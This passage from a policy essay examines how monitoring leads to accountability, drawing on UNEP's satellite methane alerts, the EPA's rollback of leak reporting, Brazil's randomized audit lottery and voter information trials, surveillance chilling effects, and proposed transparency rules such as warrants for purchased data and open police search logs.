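From January 2024 to February 2026, the model's detections led to 2,776 notifications about 458 oil and gas sources in 25 countries. One source, a gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, had leaked since at least 1999 and was releasing about 27,500 tonnes a year. UNEP began sending notifications about it in June 2024, Algerian officials agreed to investigate, and the leak stopped that October. In Libya, the model detected a previously unknown leak from tanks of drilling mud, and the operator ended it by using up the mud.

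UNEP (2026) said in June that it had used several satellites to send more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, and that 13% got a response. It counts a response when someone investigates the alert and sends information back, even if nobody fixes the leak. The rate rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, according to The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*, but that rapid improvement seems to have stalled.

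Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026), published in November, has the newest count of actual fixes, at 46 major sources in 13 countries. Because one leak can trigger many alerts, dividing 46 by 5,000 would understate the share of leaks fixed. If all the alerts followed the model's ratio of about six per source, 5,000 alerts would cover roughly 825 sources, and about one in 18 would be fixed. This is a rough estimate, and some companies may have repaired leaks without telling UNEP.

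Technology isn't the main obstacle. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and quotes a UNEP official as saying that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them." Many repairs are cheap. UNEP can't fine anyone itself, but ten countries have reached a response rate of 80%, which suggests that governments can usually make their companies respond if they want to.

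### What a company can't hide

A company can keep its emails, pay formulas and monitoring thresholds on its own servers, where outsiders will see them only through a leak, a lawsuit or a law. It can't easily hide a ship from radar or a large plume from an infrared camera. Prices are only partly hidden, because an app has to show each customer a price and each worker an offer, but it can hide the rule that sets them until people compare what they were shown.

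After a methane plume is detected, someone still has to identify who owns the source. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues write that no complete, current database shows who owns the world's oil and gas facilities, so UNEP's staff have to work out whom to contact. A company that sells a leaking well to an obscure subsidiary makes the alert harder to deliver, even though the methane is still visible.

Disclosure laws can open some of firms' internal records. Two Amazon workers organized a large study of how the company monitored its staff, and soon afterward Minnesota lawmakers made large companies disclose their quotas and measures of work speed. The timing doesn't prove that the study led to the law, but the law gave warehouse workers standards they would otherwise have had to work out for themselves. Italian authorities fined the delivery company Deliveroo because its monitoring algorithms broke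 European rules on privacy and transparency.

Laws can also require companies to respond to what outsiders find. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a "super emitter" program that requires oil and gas companies to respond when third parties report large leaks they have detected remotely. It would let an American campaign group with satellite data compel a company to respond, which UNEP cannot do. But the Trump administration delayed the program until 2027, and in October 2026 the EPA said it would propose scrapping it, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026). The agency says this would save $45 billion a year and argues that burdens on producers raise families' fuel bills.

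The EPA also wants to stop collecting much of the greenhouse gas data that companies report. About 8,200 large emitters have had to file these figures every year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). In September 2025 the agency proposed ending the requirement for 46 categories of emitters. While it worked on the change, it moved the deadline for the 2025 figures from March to October 30, 2026 (EPA, 2026).

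Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the agency to keep the program. Resilience's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) reports that the industry was privately trying to weaken the program's revised method for counting methane, which companies feared would make them disclose much higher emissions.

Satellites can't fully replace those reports. UNEP's model would probably miss a leak of half a tonne an hour, but over a year such a leak would release about 4,400 tonnes, a sixth of what came out of Hassi Messaoud. More sensitive satellites exist but cover less ground. The public may have to rely on the company to look for leaks of that size and report what it finds.

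## What happens after something is found

A state can detain someone, issue a fine or refuse a permit without asking anyone, but journalists and citizens have to persuade a court, a legislature, an employer or the voters to act. Often nothing happens, as with most of UNEP's methane alerts. A state may also act on thin evidence, because an analyst may fear more blame for ignoring a real threat than for acting on a false one, as Just Security points out.

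Whether exposure works is hard to measure because scandals don't happen at random. If a newspaper investigates a mayor who was already losing support, its reporting can appear to have caused the mayor's defeat. Brazil avoided this problem in 2003, when it began using a lottery to choose which towns to audit.

### Brazil's audit lottery

The CGU, the audit office that later built Alice, chose which municipalities to audit in a public draw held alongside the national lottery, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. It began with 26 municipalities and later drew up to 60 at a time, leaving out the largest cities. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each, going through the accounts for federal money and checking that the roads and schools existed. The office sent its reports to prosecutors, the audit court and the local legislature, and released summaries online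 and to the media.

In São Francisco do Conde, auditors found that the town had paid R$5 million for nine kilometers of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor, which had no experience in construction, had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work and had given the mayor an apartment.

Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to test whether voters punish this. They studied 373 first-term mayors who could run again in October 2004. The lottery decided whether a town's audit came before or after the election. For each town they counted cases of rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated bills, then estimated:

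*re-election = α + β₀ × violations + β₁ × early audit + β₂ × (early audit × violations)*

*β₀* measures how corrupt mayors do when voters haven't seen the audit, *β₁* is the effect of publishing a clean report, and *β₂* is the extra effect of each violation. The full version also accounts for differences between states, towns and mayors. In the preferred estimate, *β₁* is about +7 percentage points and *β₂* is −7. Publication therefore helped clean mayors a little and made no difference to those with one violation. It cut the chance of re-election by 7 points for mayors with two violations and 14 points for those with three, from a normal rate of about 43%.

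These effects mostly canceled out, so the audits had no clear effect on the average mayor. Voters seem to have assumed their mayor was somewhat corrupt and reacted when the report was better or worse than they expected.

The preferred estimate is fairly fragile. It leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations, and even then *β₂* is significant only at the 10% level. With those towns included, a mayor's estimated loss is about 4 points per violation, which could easily be due to chance. In another version, which keeps every town but lets the effect level off, the drop at three violations is about 18 points and is significant.

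Local radio made the effects larger. In towns with one station, publishing two violations cut a mayor's chances of reelection by 11 points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised them by 17. Few people in small towns read newspapers, but many listen to AM stations, whose hosts take calls about bad services and corruption. The lottery didn't assign radio stations, so some other feature of those towns could explain the difference, though the result held after accounting for education, population and political competition. Rival candidates also spread the news. In one small town in Alagoas, the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

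### Fear of prosecution

Because the lottery ran for years, it picked some towns more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, a modest gain. In a sample of reports, auditors found that 30% of the money they checked had not gone where it should, and an 8% cut would still leave more than 27%.

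An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. To find out why corruption fell, the researchers modeled several possible causes: voters removing corrupt mayors, and mayors behaving because they wanted another term or feared the law. Fear of legal consequences explained 72% of the fall, though that share depends on the model's assumptions.

Later work gives it some support. For *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) had GPT-4 classify all 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages, which nobody had managed by hand. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read them for about $30. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so first-term mayors have a reason to impress voters that second-term mayors lack. First-term mayors were less corrupt in 2003 and 2004, but the difference disappeared from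 2005 to 2012 and returned from 2013 to 2015. Prosecution was also more common for mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 than for those elected before or after. Perhaps fear of prosecution restrained both groups in those years, so the prospect of reelection made little further difference.

GPT-4's measure of corruption is noisy. It correlated with human coders' measures at 0.44 to 0.47, but the human coders' measures correlated with each other at only 0.48 to 0.71.

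Audit offices could also use AI to choose whom to audit. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025) simulates audits targeted by a model that predicts corruption from town budgets. The targeted audits found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of audits assigned by lottery. But a mayor who learns which budget patterns attract auditors can change the budget, and a losing party can accuse the model of bias. A public lottery avoids both problems, so audit offices would benefit from keeping some random audits.

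### Flyers that changed nothing

Other attempts to inform voters have mostly failed. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on six coordinated randomized trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with about 24,000 people in all. In the two months before an election, researchers gave voters facts about their politicians by flyer, text message or video. Bad news changed support for the incumbent by +0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and good news had no larger effect.

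Voters say they would punish corruption much more than they actually do. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined many experiments and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in hypothetical elections posed in surveys, and zero in real ones. To reject a corrupt candidate, a real voter may have to give up a preferred party or a mayor who fixes the roads, whereas a survey respondent gives up nothing.

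The findings on the flyers and the Brazilian audits conflict less than they seem to. Ferraz and Finan mainly measured who won, and a small change in votes can decide a close race. In their data, each violation cut the mayor's margin of victory by about 3.4 points, the equivalent of 1.7 voters in every 100 switching to the main rival. Dunning and colleagues could reliably detect only a change of about 5 voters in 100.

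Voters' response to a finding also depends on what they already believe. In a Mexican trial, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) found that voters rarely punished a party for misspending if they already thought the party was corrupt. Telling voters about the audits raised the incumbents' vote share by two points on average, according to EGAP, a network of researchers.

The audits in Brazil were also more public than a flyer. People who hear a report on the radio know that their neighbors heard it too, and rival candidates can campaign on it. Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020), in *Publicizing Malfeasance*, found that in Mexico each additional local station increased voters' punishment of serious misspending and their reward for a clean record by up to one percentage point. In a later trial, millions of Mexicans were shown Facebook ads about audits. Parties with almost no corruption gained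 6 to 7 points where the ads ran, according to J-PAL's *Impacts of Nonpartisan Political Information on Electoral Accountability in Mexico*. But publicity doesn't reliably work. In three of Dunning and colleagues' trials, some voters got the information at public meetings or in similar settings, and bad news still had no clear effect.

Nor does a flyer bring a prosecutor, and prosecution seems to have done most of the work in Brazil.

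In the earlier illustration, AI raised a newsroom's findings with consequences from 1 to 50, but that holds only if the fiftieth story is as likely to have consequences as the first. If readers already think that officials are corrupt, dozens of stories confirming it may change few votes, and prosecutors can take only so many cases. A newsroom might achieve more by using AI to find the one case that would surprise people.

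### How surveillance chills

Monitoring can also change what people do before anyone imposes a penalty. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), Penney and Schneier list four things that produce a chilling effect: surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority. The effect is stronger when more of these are present, and Penney and Schneier expect AI to combine all four.

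Their example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job, couldn't repay his loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection. A large electronic billboard then displayed his face, name and ID number, with a message that he was untrustworthy, so everyone else at the crossing could see that the same might happen to them.

Lawyers usually attribute chilling effects to fear of a legal penalty. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2025) proposes that people who feel watched also conform, becoming more compliant and doing what they think others expect. This would explain why people avoid even legal activities.

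Conformity would also block the kind of change that Penney and Schneier illustrate with same-sex relationships and marijuana. Some people had to break the law and show others that no harm followed, and few would try if a machine enforced every rule.

Penney and Schneier go too far when they say that social progress "becomes impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. Movements also advance through lawsuits, elections and people who choose to be visible. The crowd in Leipzig marched in 1989 despite one of the densest networks of informants in history. Penney and Schneier would answer that East Germany relied on human spies and was primitive by comparison. That is true, but it also means that no past society can confirm their prediction.

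### Wikipedia after Snowden

The best-known measurement comes from Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), an article with the same title as the book. Penney compared how many people read Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when the Snowden leaks revealed PRISM, an NSA program that collected data from internet companies. Traffic to articles about terrorist groups and their techniques fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and by more for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. Penney found both an immediate drop and a change in the long-term trend. Articles about US security forces, the comparison group, lost far fewer readers, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*.

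The drop may have other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded by the summer anyway. The comparison articles only partly account for this, since the bombing may not have made people as curious about security agencies.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. An earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leaks, but Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* notes that searches recovered within a few months. In the book's introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney calls his findings "clear and compelling evidence". They are decent evidence that some people avoided some subjects, but they can't show that anyone stayed away from a protest, which is a much bigger step than not opening a web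 page.

The leak caused the chill, since the NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013 and readers who didn't know about it had no reason to change their habits. A government that wants obedience therefore has a reason to advertise its surveillance, as Beijing does with its billboard, while one that wants to catch people has a reason to hide it. Journalists who expose a secret program may frighten some of the people they are trying to protect, but people can't vote against a program or sue over it unless they know it exists.

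### Officials who stop writing things down

Officials also change their behavior when they expect someone to look, which is a welcome chilling effect. When Brazil's audit lottery picked a neighboring town, mayors in places with local media reduced their corruption by 7.5%, although the draw did not lead to audits of their own towns.

Avis and colleagues tested whether officials had simply become better at hiding corruption and found no support for this. One reason may be that the auditors checked physical goods as well as paperwork. In Capelinha, officials had produced fake receipts for R$166,000 of medical goods, but the town had no record of the goods entering storage.

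Officials can hide conversations much more easily than a missing road. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with some messages set to disappear. The public found out only because one of the officials had added a journalist by mistake. AI makes this kind of evasion more tempting because officials can no longer count on thousands of old emails going unread.

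Evasion can cancel the benefit of better monitoring. In a hypothetical case, an official can take a $50,000 bribe, and getting caught would cost the official the equivalent of $400,000.

| Situation | Chance of getting caught | Expected cost | Takes the bribe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people read the emails | 5% | $20,000 | Yes |
| AI reads all the emails | 20% | $80,000 | No |
| The official avoids email, at $5,000 in inconvenience | 5% | $25,000 | Yes |

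In the last row, the monitoring has only destroyed the record. A law could restore the deterrent by penalizing officials who leave no record. If using a private chat for official business by itself cost the official more than another $25,000, for example through a suspension, the bribe would no longer be worth taking.

Honest officials may go off the record too. An engineer who fears that a blunt email will end up in a newspaper may phone in a safety warning instead, and after an accident nobody can prove the warning existed. Officials do need some privacy to suggest bad ideas and change their minds. Releasing their discussions a few years after a decision would protect some of that privacy while keeping the evidence. Any delay in recording is harder to justify for the police, because if an officer switches off a body camera during a search, there is only the officer's word against a civilian's.

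### Five rules compared

Penney and Schneier propose bans on facial recognition, stronger privacy law, limits on AI, and breaking up alliances between governments and technology companies. These proposals mostly restrain states and firms. A ban on facial recognition that applied to everyone would also stop activists from using it on masked agents. Other rules would help citizens and journalists more directly.

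| Rule | Step it changes | Main cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for purchased data | Obtaining records, for the state | Slower investigations | FBI, intelligence agencies, data brokers |
| A right to record officials | Obtaining records, for outsiders | Crowding and harassment of officers | Police unions, DHS |
| Search logs open to outsiders | Obtaining and verifying, for outsiders | Risk of exposing investigations | Police departments |
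| Independent custody of records | Obtaining and analyzing, for outsiders | A new office to fund and secure | Police unions and managers |
| Protection for sources | Obtaining records, for outsiders | Harmful leaks become harder to trace | Security agencies |

Requiring a warrant for purchased data would probably do the most to limit mass searches, because an agency would need a reason before it searched. The burden on police would be smaller than it might seem. In the Virginia robbery behind *Chatrie*, police had no suspect and still got a warrant. A warrant is harder to require for intelligence work, because analysts often search before they know of any crime. But during the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence program used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and antiwar groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Internal rules are a weak substitute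 for a warrant because a president can replace them. In June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how.

Several US appeals courts have recognized a right to film police in public. Officers reasonably want space to work, and Indiana, Louisiana and Florida have passed laws that let them order people to stay 25 feet away, though courts have blocked some of these laws. The right to film is less useful if viewers can't identify the officers, and states have so far failed to make federal agents remove their masks.

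Open search logs would be cheap, since systems such as Flock's already create them. Police could delay publication until a case closes and remove victims' names. The main weakness is that officers enter vague reasons, so someone with access to the case files has to check a sample. An inspector who checked a random 1% of searches would probably miss an officer who made one improper search. For an officer who made 50, the chance of checking at least one is:

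*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%*

Applied to the 12 million license plate searches that the Electronic Frontier Foundation analyzed, this rule would mean 120,000 checks, or about 31 for each police agency over ten months. The rule should cover every supplier. Some cities, including Denver, are dropping Flock, but Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* (2026) quotes a warning that switching to Axon's cameras won't necessarily give residents more privacy.

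Independent custody would go further by taking body-camera footage and similar records out of the sole control of the people they show. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* argues that departments increasingly use the cameras to investigate the public rather than to check on officers, partly because the law leaves most of the choices to departments. An outside custodian could keep reviewing footage after a police department lost interest, whereas Aurora could end AI review by letting a contract lapse. But the custodian would hold a very sensitive archive, and a hostile mayor could cut its budget or appoint a friend to run it.

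Protection for sources matters most when officials control every other way to get a record. The PRESS Act, which would have limited the federal government's power to make journalists reveal their sources, passed the House in 2024. Senator Tom Cotton, who later defended the FBI's data purchases, blocked it in the Senate that December. Critics of such laws worry that they would shield people who leak real military secrets, and it is hard to define who counts as a journalist. Shield laws also protect sources less than they used to, because an agency may be able to identify a source from purchased phone locations or writing style without asking the journalist, so sources would need the warrant rule as well.

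Four of these five rules mainly give outsiders more to find, and none requires anyone to act on what they find. Simulations by Avis and colleagues suggest that this is a serious gap. Making legal penalties 10% heavier in the model reduced corruption by about 10%, and raising the chance of an audit by 10% reduced it by 9% to 15%. Telling every town about its neighbors' audits had only a modest effect. An inspector or custodian should therefore be able to send cases to a prosecutor, who would have to bring charges or publicly explain why not. Prosecutors would probably resist, because they value their freedom to choose cases and would need more staff.
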